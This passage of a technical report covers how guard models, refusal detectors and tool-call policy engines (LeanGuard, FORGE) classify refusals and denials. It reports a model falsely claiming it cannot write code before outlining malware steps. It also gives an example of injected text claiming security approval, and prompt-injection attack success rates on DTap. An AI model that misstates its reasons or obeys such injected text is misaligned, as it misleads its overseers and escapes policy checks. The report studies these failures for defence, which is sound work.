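| any-guardrail | `content_safety` | `content_safety`, loosely | `pii` (personal data) | **No match** |
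| EU database | **No clear match** | Self-harm, in some cases | Data protection and privacy | Intellectual property |

The dosage question is the clearest example of one question fitting more than one category. A guard might treat it as medical advice or as a sign that the person plans an overdose, and the two readings call for very different responses. A company that mapped every refused dosage question to S6 would hide the people most in need of help.

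A vendor may still be able to detect content marked "No match". Azure, for example, has a separate filter for protected text such as song lyrics. But its result isn't one of the four harm categories and has no severity level, so a record designed around those categories would have no field for it.

The malware column shows the label a guard would probably choose if it refused, although none of the definitions makes malware analysis a crime. A program can translate Anthropic's "cyber" into S2, but nobody could recover "cyber" from S2 alone, because S2 also covers offenses unrelated to computers.

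Published crosswalks have the same problems. *Lost in Localization* (2025) mapped the categories of 11 guards onto its own taxonomy, in which several subjects have two levels. It mapped Azure's "Hate" to "Insults or Hate", though Amazon's filter has a separate category for each. It also mapped OpenAI's "self-harm/intent" to level 1 self-harm and "self-harm/instructions" to level 2, but OpenAI treats them as different kinds of content and doesn't rank them.

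A category can also be wider than the one it maps to. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small guard with seven categories mapped to AILuminate codes. It lists the guard's harmful advice category as a "superset of S6" because the guard's category also covers other ways advice can harm a person. A crosswalk should record whether each match is exact, broader, narrower or partial, because a pair of codes alone looks like an exact match.

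*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* treats each mapping as a judgment rather than a measurement and keeps the original label in every row, so a reader who disagrees with a mapping can check the original label and choose another category.

### Rules that protect a business

Some refusals don't fit any harm taxonomy. For example, Anthropic's "frontier_llm" category is for refusals that enforce a ban on building competing models. The nearest hazard in AILuminate is intellectual property, but a developer can train a rival model without copying anyone's protected work. If a company classified these refusals under a harm, the number of harmful requests in its safety statistics would rise whenever its staff worked on AI models.

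A customer's own rules can also cause refusals that some category lists don't cover. A bank might tell its chatbot to refuse questions about anything except banking. If the chatbot then refuses a question about football, Mozilla's `off_topic` category covers the refusal, but AILuminate has no category for it because the question isn't hazardous.

The EU's separation of ground and category solves most of this. A "frontier_llm" refusal could have "commercial terms" as its ground and "AI development" as its category, while a "bio" refusal would have "usage policy" and "biology". The reviewer could then leave the "frontier_llm" refusal out of a safety report without having to decide which harm it resembles.

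### How often guard models disagree

Two guards can disagree about whether a text is unsafe, or agree that it is unsafe but disagree about why. Researchers have measured both kinds of disagreement, mostly using open models and test datasets rather than logs from working products. The results show how much labels can differ, but they don't give an error rate for the engineer's company.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, asked five small open models 346 harmful questions, with and without documents from Wikipedia. They then classified the responses with Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard. Agreement between Llama Guard and WildGuard was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two classifiers agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. ShieldGemma's agreement with the other two was lower, at 0.47 and 0.48.

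The guards' overall flag rates were fairly close, but their rates for individual subjects were not.

| Subject of the question | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

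ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit content. None clearly covers fraud, which probably explains most of the gap. If the engineer's company replaced Llama Guard with ShieldGemma, its count of cybersecurity flags might fall by four-fifths even if its staff asked the same questions.

The gap can be larger on ordinary material. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three guards on 258 counseling transcripts. Llama Guard flagged 28%, OpenAI's moderation model 2% and ShieldGemma 1%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for specialized advice, a category the other two don't have. Therapists give advice all the time, so most of the difference came from the list of categories. Despite its higher flag rate, Llama Guard found only 34% of the toxic responses the researchers had marked.

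Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared guard models on 308,308 sentences from the web, chosen because they mention gender or regional origin. MD-Judge, a research model, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard agreed with a kappa of 0.604. Llama Guard agreed much less with both, with a kappa of 0.340 for MD-Judge and 0.301 for Qwen3Guard. The three also flagged sentences for different reasons. Among sentences that simpler filters had passed, intellectual property and privacy made up 68.6% of Llama Guard's flags, while 75.1% of MD-Judge's were for "Representation & Toxicity". Qwen3Guard's flags were spread over illegal acts, politics, sexual content and unethical acts.

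These were isolated sentences rather than requests to a chatbot, and the researchers counted Qwen3Guard's middle verdict, "controversial", as unsafe. The kappas might therefore differ for real prompts. The difference in reasons is harder to dismiss, because it follows the taxonomies the developers used in training.

Sharing one taxonomy reduces disagreement but doesn't remove it. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined nine datasets into a benchmark of 32,460 samples with 15 unsafe categories. Converting the old labels to the new categories introduced errors, so they relabeled every sample. Three commercial models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, classified each sample using the same 15 categories. All three agreed on both the verdict and the categories for 20,133 samples (62%), and people decided the rest. Of the unsafe samples, 35% belonged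 to more than one category, so a record with room for only one would lose information.

Mo and colleagues then tested existing guards on the new categories. They scored category labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a guard misses labels or adds wrong ones. The table shows the results for one version of Llama Guard 3.

| Test | Safe or unsafe, accuracy | Naming the category, average F1 |
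|---|---|---|
| Without training on the benchmark | 70.0% | 3.9 |
| After training on the benchmark | 88.2% | 68.8 |
| After training, on data from two sources it hadn't seen | 84.8% | 28.9 |

The score of 3.9 mainly shows that a guard trained on one taxonomy can't easily classify content under another. Training fixed much of this, but on unfamiliar data the category score fell by more than half while safe-or-unsafe accuracy hardly changed. A company that moves its guard to a new product should therefore expect the policy area labels to become unreliable before the blocking decisions do.

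Kim and colleagues tried a simpler solution, giving one guard the category definitions of another. The results were unreliable, and OpenAI's model can't take new categories at all. The original *Llama Guard* paper (2023) reported more success with a similar approach. Llama Guard scored 0.847 on OpenAI's test data when it used OpenAI's categories, close to the 0.856 of OpenAI's own tool. On Meta's test data, however, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's tool scored 0.764. A guard's score on its vendor's own categories is a poor guide to how it will perform on another vendor's categories.

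Guards still make mistakes even when they have the taxonomy. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) tested models on unsafe examples that combine text and images. The best guard chose the right one of 15 categories for 2,990 of 3,900 examples, or 76.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 73.3%. One of the most common errors was labeling fraud as a violation of personal property. Since fraud often involves taking somebody's property, some of these errors may be due to overlap between the categories.

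Narrow categories are usually harder to get right than broad ones. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy by category, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each of the seven narrow categories scored lower than its broad category. For example, self-harm scored 0.841 and self-harm instructions scored 0.673. This measure tends to be lower for rare content, so the narrow categories may be somewhat more accurate than their scores suggest. A record that stores both levels would let a reviewer rely on the broad label when the narrow one seems wrong.

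### Severity, probability and confidence

Severity is how much harm the content could do if it is what it appears to be. Probability is how likely the content is to belong in the category. Confidence is the classifier's own score for that likelihood. It equals the probability only if the classifier is *calibrated*, which means that about 80 of every 100 texts with a score of 0.8 belong in the category.

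Vendors and researchers often confuse confidence, probability and severity. OpenAI describes its category scores as the model's confidence. Mozilla's page on the same tool, *OpenAI Moderation*, calls them calibrated probabilities, and Kim and colleagues call them severity scores. A developer who read them as severity scores might treat a 0.99 for "harassment" as an extreme case, when it could be a mild insult that the model classified with high confidence.

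Suppose the engineer's company uses two filters. Filter A rates severity, while Filter B rates probability and labels anything from 0.4 to 0.7 "medium" and anything higher "high".

| Request | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| "Help me get into my roommate's streaming account." | Low | High (0.97) |
| "Write a program that steals saved passwords from a browser." | **Medium** | High (0.99) |
| "Shut down every pump controller on this network." | High | **Medium** (0.55) |

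Filter A rates a request "medium" if it is clearly harmful but limited in its effects. Filter B gives the same rating to a request about a city's water pumps that could be either routine maintenance or an attack on the water supply. A rule that blocks everything above "medium" would stop the pump request under Filter A but let it through under Filter B. Converting the words to numbers wouldn't help, because Filter A rates how severe the harm would be and Filter B rates how likely it is.

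Severity scales can also differ, since each vendor decides where "medium" begins. A single level can cover very different content. In Microsoft's Azure definitions for violence, medium includes both historical references to genocide, without endorsement, and instructions for a violent act against a person. By default, Azure's filter for text models in its catalog blocks content at medium severity or higher, so a history student and a would-be attacker could get the same refusal with the same severity, and sorting refusals by severity alone would not separate them.

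Severity numbers also need a label that identifies their scale. Microsoft's *Public Preview*, an announcement of the Azure service, gives the four levels as 0, 2, 4 and 6. WSO2 lets customers of its gateway set a threshold from 0 to 7 for the same service. A log entry that contains only "severity: 4" could therefore mean the third of four levels or the fifth of eight.

Thresholds are also confusing because a low threshold makes a strict filter. Microsoft's "low" setting flags everything from low severity upward, while "high" flags only the worst content. Microsoft's own documentation wrongly describes "low" as the least restrictive setting and "high" as the most restrictive. An administrator who trusted that description and chose "high" for safety would let the most content through. If a record contains the word "high", it should show whether the word refers to the content's severity or the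 filter's setting.

Llama Guard does not rate severity. Its score is the probability the model assigns to the first word of its verdict, and Meta uses this as the probability that the text is unsafe. The score applies to the whole verdict, so if the verdict lists S2 and S7, the score doesn't show which code is more certain.

Such scores can also be badly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measured the average gap between guards' confidence and their accuracy on seven sets of prompts. For the original Llama Guard, the gap ranged from 9.0 to 68.1 percentage points, with an average of 28.5. WildGuard's average was 14.4. At a gap of about 30 points, a guard that reports 90% confidence might be right only 60% of the time. Newer guards may do better, but a single model's gap can vary so widely between sets of prompts that a company has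 to check calibration on its own traffic.

Calibration can also change without anyone telling the people who read the log. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that rules based on its scores may need adjustment. A score of 0.7 in June may not mean the same thing as 0.7 in December, so the log should include the model's version with each score.

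## Classifying refusals that a model writes in prose

A classifier that blocks a request can return a category and a score, but a model that declines one usually returns only text. OpenAI's refusal part marks some of these replies as refusals but doesn't categorize them. For the rest, a company needs a second program to decide whether each reply is a refusal and, if so, what reason the model gave. Current programs detect refusals fairly well, but the reasons are much harder to use, partly because people disagree about how to label them and a model can give a false one.

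### How programs detect a refusal

Companies and researchers use four main methods:

- *Keyword matching* searches the reply for phrases such as "I cannot".
- *Embedding similarity* converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for replies whose numbers are close to those of known refusals.
- *A trained classifier* learns the difference from labeled examples.
- *A language model as judge* reads the reply and labels it by following written instructions.

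*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested three detectors on 200 replies that 32 models gave to requests to design toxins. Two people labeled each reply and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Detector | Overall accuracy | Share of refusals it found | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 keyword phrases | 77.5% | 56.4% | 93.0% |
| Small model trained to spot refusals | 90.0% | 92.6% | 87.0% |
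| GPT-4o as judge | 94.0% | 89.4% | 97.7% |

The keyword list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined in indirect language. The two people initially agreed on 90.5% of the replies, so the other two detectors were about as consistent as a second human reader.

Keyword matching did better in two other studies. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of replies, compared with 96.3% for WildGuard. In *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a phrase matcher that read only the first 600 characters of each reply agreed with a panel of three AI judges on 97.3% of 150 replies. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the matcher missed.

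The results probably vary because some models phrase their refusals more uniformly than others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* that when GPT-4o refused without giving a reason, it used the same sentence 72% of the time. A keyword list catches a fixed sentence easily but needs regular updates. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate was 0–4%. A list built around "I'm sorry" would now miss most refusals from these companies' models.

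Some refusals contain no telltale phrase. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes Chinese models that respond to politically sensitive questions by changing the subject, leaving out information or repeating the state's position.

Keywords also match statements that a model is unable to do something, even when it isn't refusing. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) searched 450 conversations for phrases such as "I am unable to" and found them in 138. These phrases were most common when the user wanted something other than text.

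Embedding similarity finds rephrased refusals that a keyword list would miss. Von Recum and colleagues used it to collect refusals from public training data. They averaged the embeddings of known refusals, searched for replies close to that average, and had a language model check the candidates before adding any. The check matters because a reply can be close to a refusal in topic or tone without being one. A search that starts from known refusals is likely to find more of the same kind and overlook unusual ones.

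A trained classifier can fail if its training data doesn't resemble the company's traffic. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that ready-made refusal classifiers may miss the way a particular application declines requests. Developers can also choose a classifier that measures the wrong thing. Llama Guard judges whether text is unsafe, so it can miss a polite refusal of a harmless request, because the refusal itself is safe. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that Llama Guard usually reported fewer mistaken refusals than phrase matching did. The exception was a base model, which hasn't learned to follow instructions and so doesn't use the standard refusal phrases.

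### Judges that refuse to judge

A language model is the most flexible detector, but it may refuse to label text about something harmful. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) used a Claude model as the judge, and 34 of the judge's 800 calls ended with the stop reason "refusal". The researchers labeled those 34 items by hand. When Li and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge, Anthropic's service blocked 5 of 100 items, three of which contained the same request for malware. Von Recum and colleagues couldn't evaluate OpenAI's o1 as a classifier because it refused so often.

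These gaps are small, but if the engineer's company used a judge to sort its agents' refusals, the ones about malware would be the most likely to come back without a label. The security team wants to count those cases, so the log needs a separate value for "the judge refused", just as it does for a skipped check.

A catch-all label can also make counts inaccurate. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a judge sort 4,065 refusals into safety refusals, insufficient information and "other". The judge returned nothing for 4% of them, and the researchers counted those as "other". They read the replies labeled "other" and found that most could have been safety refusals, so the safety total was probably too low.

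A company can reduce both the cost and the number of blocked calls by matching common refusal sentences first and sending only the remaining replies to a language model. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) listed the refusal sentences that each model repeated most often and checked them by hand. Matching those sentences classified about 72% of the replies, and a language model labeled the rest. The combined labels had an average F1 score of about 92.5 out of 100 when compared with those of two human annotators. However, matching would count a reply that opens with a standard apology and then answers the question as a refusal, and the language model would never check it.

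### "Cannot" and "should not"

Once a program has found a refusal, the most useful distinction is whether the model lacked the ability or declined because of a rule. If the engineer's agent reports that it can't unpack her file, she may need to give it a tool if it lacks one, or get verified access if a rule stopped it.

In December 2024, von Recum and colleagues published an early large taxonomy of refusals, with 16 categories divided into "should not" and "cannot". The "should not" categories include illegality, privacy, intellectual property, dangerous information, explicit or offensive content, and instructions from the developer. The "cannot" categories include a missing skill, a format the model can't handle, a question with a false premise, and several kinds of missing information.

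The researchers labeled 8,650 refusals, most of them from public collections of chatbot conversations and training examples. GPT-4o suggested a label for each one, and one of eight people checked it. For a harder test, four people independently labeled 501 varied cases without seeing suggestions.

The four all chose the same single category in only 27% of cases, and in about 10% they used four or more categories between them. The researchers also compared each person with the majority using Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa. The scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.61, below the 0.67 that researchers usually want before drawing even tentative conclusions. The researchers had picked unusual cases to make the test difficult, so everyday refusals may be easier to label. But many disagreements arose because the model had refused in one short sentence without explaining why,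 which is common in practice.

Programs did no better than the people:

| Labeler | Matched the majority of the four people |
|---|---|
| Classifier using embeddings | 52.5% |
| Mistral Large, the best language model tested | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | 51.1% |
| Classifier based on BERT, an older and smaller language model | 37.0% |

Random guessing would have scored 6–8%. Newer models would probably score higher, but a program can't be very accurate on cases where people disagree on the answer. The embedding classifier's main advantage was its price, which the researchers estimated at about half a cent per 1,000 refusals, compared with about $10 for GPT-4o. A company could therefore afford to run it on every reply.

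Von Recum and colleagues also did not train the classifiers to recognize refusals that follow the developer's own instructions. They excluded this category because most public datasets contain no system prompts, and because realistic examples are hard to generate when a developer can forbid almost anything. Yet it might be the category that helps the engineer most, since a colleague could fix such a refusal by editing the system prompt.

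The researchers also recorded a confidence score with each label. They discarded the scores because the language model always gave high ones and the human labelers rarely changed the default of 100.

### Why the categories overlap

Von Recum and colleagues argue that no intuitive set of refusal categories can be mutually exclusive. For example, if a user asks a text-only model for a graphic image, the model should not produce it because the content breaks a rule, and cannot produce it because it only writes text. Either reason is enough for a refusal. They also argue that for almost any set of categories, someone can construct a request that belongs to all of them.

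The argument is convincing about why a model *could* refuse, but it doesn't show that every label has to be ambiguous. A company can store several reasons, as a policy engine can when an upload breaks three rules. Or it can label only the reason the model wrote, and use a fixed rule to choose one if it wrote more than one. Li and colleagues took the second approach in August 2026.

### Separating the action, the reason and the phrasing

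Li and colleagues describe each reply in three layers. The first is whether the model completed the task, completed part of it, or didn't do it. If the model didn't do the task, the second layer is the reason it gave, and the third is how it phrased the refusal, such as whether it apologized, criticized the request or provided an alternative.

The second layer has four values:

- *Bare*: the model gave no reason.
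- *Capacity*: the model claimed that it lacked an ability, a tool or information.
- *Policy*: the model cited its own rules, guidelines or programming.
- *Ethics*: the model called the request harmful, illegal or wrong.

A refusal is classified as policy if the model attributes it to an outside rule ("My guidelines don't allow this") and as ethics if the model presents it as a judgment about the request ("this would hurt people"). The same company policy could be the reason for both.

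If a reply gives several reasons, the label follows the one closest to the refusal phrase. "I can't help because this could hurt people, and my guidelines forbid it" counts as ethics, but it would count as policy if the two reasons were swapped. The rule is somewhat arbitrary but easy to apply. Two of the researchers independently labeled 100 replies and agreed on the action and reason for every one. Other people would probably agree less often, because these two had developed the categories together over several rounds of practice. Still, four broad categories and a tie-breaking rule are easier to apply than 16 overlapping categories.

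GPT-5.5 then labeled all 3,200 replies, which came from 16 models that each responded to 200 harmful prompts. On the 100 test replies, it matched 95% of the human labels for the action and 93.5% of those for the reason. It was less reliable at recognizing when a model had provided a safe alternative (83%).

The models refused in 77% of cases, complied fully in 17%, and complied partly in 4%. In the remaining 2%, a provider's filter blocked the reply or the judge failed to label it. Li and colleagues left the blocked replies out of the analysis of reasons because the model hadn't written anything. The table shows the reasons in the other refusals.

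| Model | Refusals | Bare | Capacity | Policy | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 157 | 145 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.3 | 175 | 16 | 1 | 6 | 152 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 157 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 110 | 5 | 0 | 23 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 154 | 105 | 2 | 19 | 28 |
| All 16 models | 2,461 | 567 | 19 | 148 | 1,727 |

The stated reason for refusing depended heavily on the model. A company that upgraded from GPT-4o to GPT-5.3 would see the "ethics" share of its refusals rise from 8% to 87%, even if its users asked the same questions.

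Ethics is cited in 70% of refusals, but it is the least informative reason for triage. Von Recum and colleagues considered a category for ethical considerations but dropped it because it overlapped with so many others. A model can call a request unethical whether the concern is malware, privacy or hate speech, so the label doesn't identify which rule applied.

### When the stated reason is false

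Models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer, or appear to cooperate without doing the task, so Li and colleagues judge the action only by what the model delivered.

A model can also give a reason that its own reply contradicts. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asked Zephyr, an older open model, for the code of a program disguised as a legitimate app. The model replied that it wasn't capable of writing code, then outlined the steps a malicious developer might take. The researchers labeled the reason "capacity" because that was the reason the model gave. Software that relied on the label would look for a model with better coding skills, when the real issue was that the user had asked for malware.

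*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* likewise reports that the assistants' explanations for refusing weren't always correct. Capacity claims made up less than 1% of the refusals that Li and colleagues studied, but they used only harmful prompts. In ordinary work, agents often do lack a file or a tool, so false claims would be harder to notice among the many true ones.

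Researchers can also introduce misleading reasons when they label refusals. Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models on 141 biology prompts and sorted the refusals into 16 reasons. One was for models that claimed they couldn't do a task when the issue was whether they should. The researchers automatically assigned the reason "safety policy" whenever a provider's filter stopped a reply, and 99.8% of refusals from Anthropic's models received this label. That figure combines reasons that models wrote with blocks that came with no written reason, so it doesn't measure how Claude explains its own refusals.

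### Partial answers, alternatives and clarifying questions

A yes-or-no refusal label works poorly for replies that do some of the job. Weidener and colleagues used five labels instead:

| What the model did | Share of 13,389 replies |
|---|---|
| Answered fully | 52.8% |
| Answered but held back important parts, with a caveat | 15.8% |
| Deflected, or answered a different or narrower question | 1.1% |
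| Declined openly | 29.1% |
| Returned nothing usable | 1.3% |

The refusal rate would be 31.5% if partial answers counted as compliance and 47.3% if they counted as refusals. Partial answers were much rarer in the study by Li and colleagues, at 4%, probably because every prompt there was harmful, while many of the biology prompts were legitimate research questions.

Weidener and colleagues report that when their three judges all chose different labels, the judges nearly always agreed that the reply was a refusal and disagreed only about its type. The evidence for this is weak. When the judges split three ways, the researchers recorded the strictest label, so a reply that one judge considered a full answer could still count as a refusal. These splits affected only 2% of replies, so they hardly change the overall rates.

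Studies also differ in how they define responses between refusal and compliance. The table compares several definitions mentioned above with those in *ALTSTEER* (2026), *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) and *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025).

| What the reply does | One label | Another label |
|---|---|---|
| Offers only a safe alternative | Full refusal in *ALTSTEER* | Indirect refusal for Weidener and colleagues |
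| Answers fully but adds a disclaimer | Partial refusal for Khorramrouz and Levy | Compliance in *SomaliBench Eval* |
| Stays on topic but omits usable details | Refusal in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* | Partial compliance in *Let Them Down Easy!* |
| States that it doesn't know | Complete refusal in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* | Insufficient information for Indira Saravanan and Fraser |
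| Asks for missing information | Ambiguous in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* | Often a refusal for WildGuard |

Two published refusal rates are therefore comparable only if the studies treated these replies the same way.

Clarifying questions are the easiest replies to handle correctly. If the engineer forgets to attach her file and the model asks for it, the agent should supply the file, and no reviewer needs to see the exchange. But WildGuard tended to label such questions as refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that WildGuard's agreement with human annotators fell from 96.3% to 89.5% when the comparison included replies that the annotators had disagreed about. Those replies either asked for clarification or stated a limitation and then helped in part.

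Safe alternatives are harder to classify as refusals because they can look like complete answers. Li and colleagues found safe alternatives in 39% of refusals. If the engineer asks how her sample survives a restart, the model might write a useful page on protecting laptops from malware. A detector that checks for helpful content would count this page as an answer, though it contains nothing about her sample.

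She might also get a partial answer that explains what the program does and which servers it contacts but leaves out how it survives a restart, which is the important part for her. Li and colleagues' scheme would mark this as partial compliance and record no reason, because it assigns reasons only when the model didn't do the task. Her agent could catch the gap by checking the reply against each of her three questions, which is more reliable than asking whether the whole reply is a refusal.

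### Using the stated reason for triage

The stated reason is reliable enough for software to choose what to check next, but not to decide what happens to the request. A "cannot" claim is often easy to test. If the model writes that it has no access to a file, the agent can check whether the request included it. If it did, either the claim was wrong or something failed before the file reached the model, and a better model may not help.

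A "should not" claim is harder to test, since a statement like "this could cause harm" might come from the model's training or from the company's own system prompt. The company could send the request several times with the system prompt and several times without it, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If the refusals stop when the system prompt is removed, a colleague can probably fix the problem by editing it.

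A developer could also ask the model to report its reason in a structured form. For the engineer's partial answer, the report might look like this:

```
{
  "status": "partial",
  "missing": ["how the program survives a restart"],
  "reason": "policy"
}
```

This would solve some of the problems above. The agent wouldn't have to search for phrases, a model that tends to refuse without explanation would have to choose a reason, and the list of parts in the `missing` field would show that an answer is incomplete. That field may be the most valuable, because the agent can compare it with the reply.

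A reason reported in a field would still come from the model. Zephyr could have put "capacity" there as easily as it wrote the claim in a sentence, and the field would have looked more trustworthy. The report would also be missing whenever a classifier blocked the reply, so software would need to treat a missing report as unknown, not as success. With Claude, asking the model to explain its thinking can cause a "reasoning_extraction" refusal, so a short code from a fixed list is safer.

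None of these studies tested whether structured reasons are more accurate than prose. A company could test this by having two people label a few hundred of its own refusals and comparing their labels with the model's codes. It should repeat the test whenever it changes models, since the reasons in GPT-4o's refusals were very different from those in GPT-5.3's.

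## Reasons for denied tool calls

A policy engine checks what an agent is about to do, so its reasons for denying a tool call differ from categories such as "cyber", which describe what a request is about. The engine's reasons concern the current state of the systems involved, the order of events, the agent's authority and people's consent. Suppose the engineer's agent proposes to run her malware sample on a test machine. The engine might deny the call because the machine is still connected to the office network, because the agent hasn't saved a clean copy of the disk, or because her manager's approval expired an hour ago. The malware is the same in every case, and the engine might allow an identical call ten minutes later.

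### How a policy engine decides

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that checks each tool call against formal rules before the tool runs. The rules are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs.

When the model proposes a call, the surrounding software intercepts it, takes a snapshot of the company's records and works out the facts that the rules need, such as who owns an order. Text in a tool's output doesn't count as a fact. If the malware contains the sentence "the security team has approved this upload", that might sway the model's output but has no effect on the engine. LeanGuard also keeps a history of events, so a rule can require that something happened earlier or that a condition has held ever since.

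A policy can contain three types of rule. A *permit* places a call in an authorized class. A *requirement* sets a condition, such as the customer's confirmation. A *forbid* blocks the call outright. The engine combines them as follows:

```
allow ⇔ (p1 ∨ p2 ∨ ...) ∧ (r1 ∧ r2 ∧ ...) ∧ (¬f1 ∧ ¬f2 ∧ ...) ∧ E
```

Here p, r and f are the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to the call, and E means that every check ran without an error. The engine allows a call only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds and no check produced an error.

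Condition E closes a common loophole. If a rule forbids uploads to any service on a blocklist and the list fails to load, a poorly designed engine would find no match and allow the upload, but LeanGuard denies it.

Because the decision combines separate rules, the engine can report exactly which ones failed, which a classifier that produces a single score can't do. The researchers also proved that the program follows the formal meaning of its rules. The proof doesn't cover the translation of a company's written policy into those rules, which the researchers drafted with an AI tool and corrected by hand.

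### Five classes of denial

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. Five of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted 278 tasks under two versions of LeanGuard. It stopped 1,702 tool calls, which the researchers sorted into five classes.

| Class | What is wrong | Example | Stopped calls |
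|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid invocation | The call doesn't match the agent's tools | A required field is missing | 551 |
| State incompatibility | The current state rules the call out | The agent cancels a flight that has already left | 157 |
| Temporal incompatibility | An earlier step is missing or out of order | The agent cancels a flight before looking up its details | 411 |
| Authorization failure | The agent lacks authority or consent | The customer hasn't confirmed an exchange | 572 |
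| Policy prohibition | The policy rules the call out even with the customer's approval | The agent cancels a non-refundable ticket | 313 |

The counts add up to more than 1,702 because one call can belong to several classes. The 1,702 also include 72 calls outside the five classes, which failed because of a fault in how the software handled prices.

These counts reflect the benchmark as much as agents in general. Of the 551 invalid invocations, 534 were calls to tools outside the agent's set, nearly all by telecom agents trying to use tools on the customer's phone. Two rules that were stricter than the benchmark's own policy accounted for 164 of the temporal denials. The smallest model made 809 of the 1,702 stopped calls. A company with a stronger model and different tools should expect a different mix of reasons.

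The engineer's agent could also have calls denied for a reason that the five classes don't cover. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks and harmless tasks, LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine what they would do. Almost half were general shell commands, which can do nearly anything on a computer. An agent that analyzes malware uses such commands constantly, so its log would need a separate "effect unknown" reason.

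### Does the reason help the agent?

Joshi argued that returning "denied" without a reason encourages retries. Sankar and colleagues tested this by running every τ²-bench task once with each of two versions of the guard. One version returned only a message that the call had not run. The other also included the failed rules and a plain-language hint, such as asking the customer to confirm the exchange.

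| Result | Bare denial | Failed rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls, including repeats | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denials followed by the same call and another denial | 30% | 22% |
| Recoveries | 34 (5.5% of denied actions) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

An agent recovers when it meets the missing requirement and then carries out the action. The increase in the recovery rate is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). The evidence that the hints led to more completed tasks is weaker (p = 0.13), since a difference at least this large would appear about one time in eight even if the hints had no effect.

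Recoveries can't explain most of the gain in completed tasks. With 1,390 runs in each condition, the gain of two percentage points is about 28 runs, but the number of successful runs that included a recovery rose by only 10, from 25 to 35. The rest may come from agents wasting fewer turns, or it may be noise.

Four of the five models completed more tasks with the hints. The largest model's success rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%, although its recoveries rose from 3 to 10. It completed 43 tasks with bare denials that it failed with hints, but in 35 of those the hint run contained no denial, so no hint could have misled it. The simulated customer can respond differently each time, and with only one run per task in each condition, chance can affect the results a lot. Among tasks where at least one run had a denial, the bare version leads by 13 tasks to 9, which could easily be chance. The same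 caution applies to the other four models' gains.

The agents completed fewer tasks with the guard, but they carried out no calls that the policy forbids. Without it, they completed 72.7% of tasks and carried out at least 33 forbidden calls.

A hint could also help an attacker who has taken control of the agent through text in a document. In the DTap tests, which used hints throughout, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. In the attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard had allowed no call that changed anything, and the harm was in the agent's written answers. This is only mildly reassuring, because the agents had no permission to change anything and no way to get it, so a hint such as "ask for approval" was useless to the attacker as well.

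### Feedback that names the next step

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, an engine that tracks which events may have influenced each action. Its rules are in Datalog, a database query language. One rule reads:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The engine denies an action if it would send something outside the company, untrusted material may have influenced it, and it may carry sensitive data. Tracking what the agent reads matters because that can determine whether the same email is harmless or dangerous. If the engineer's agent reads the malware, opens a customer file and then tries to email an outside lab, this rule would stop the email.

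When FORGE denies a tool call, it returns a reason and usually a suggestion. In one demonstration, a coding agent tried to publish code that no security scanner had checked. The denial included an instruction to run the scanner, which found that an attacker could insert commands into a database query. The agent fixed the code, ran the scans and published the code without a person's help.

Palumbo and colleagues also used τ²-bench, with three commercial models that their makers have since replaced (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview). Each model attempted every task four times with the engine and four times without it.

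| Tasks | Success without FORGE | Success with FORGE |
|---|---|---|
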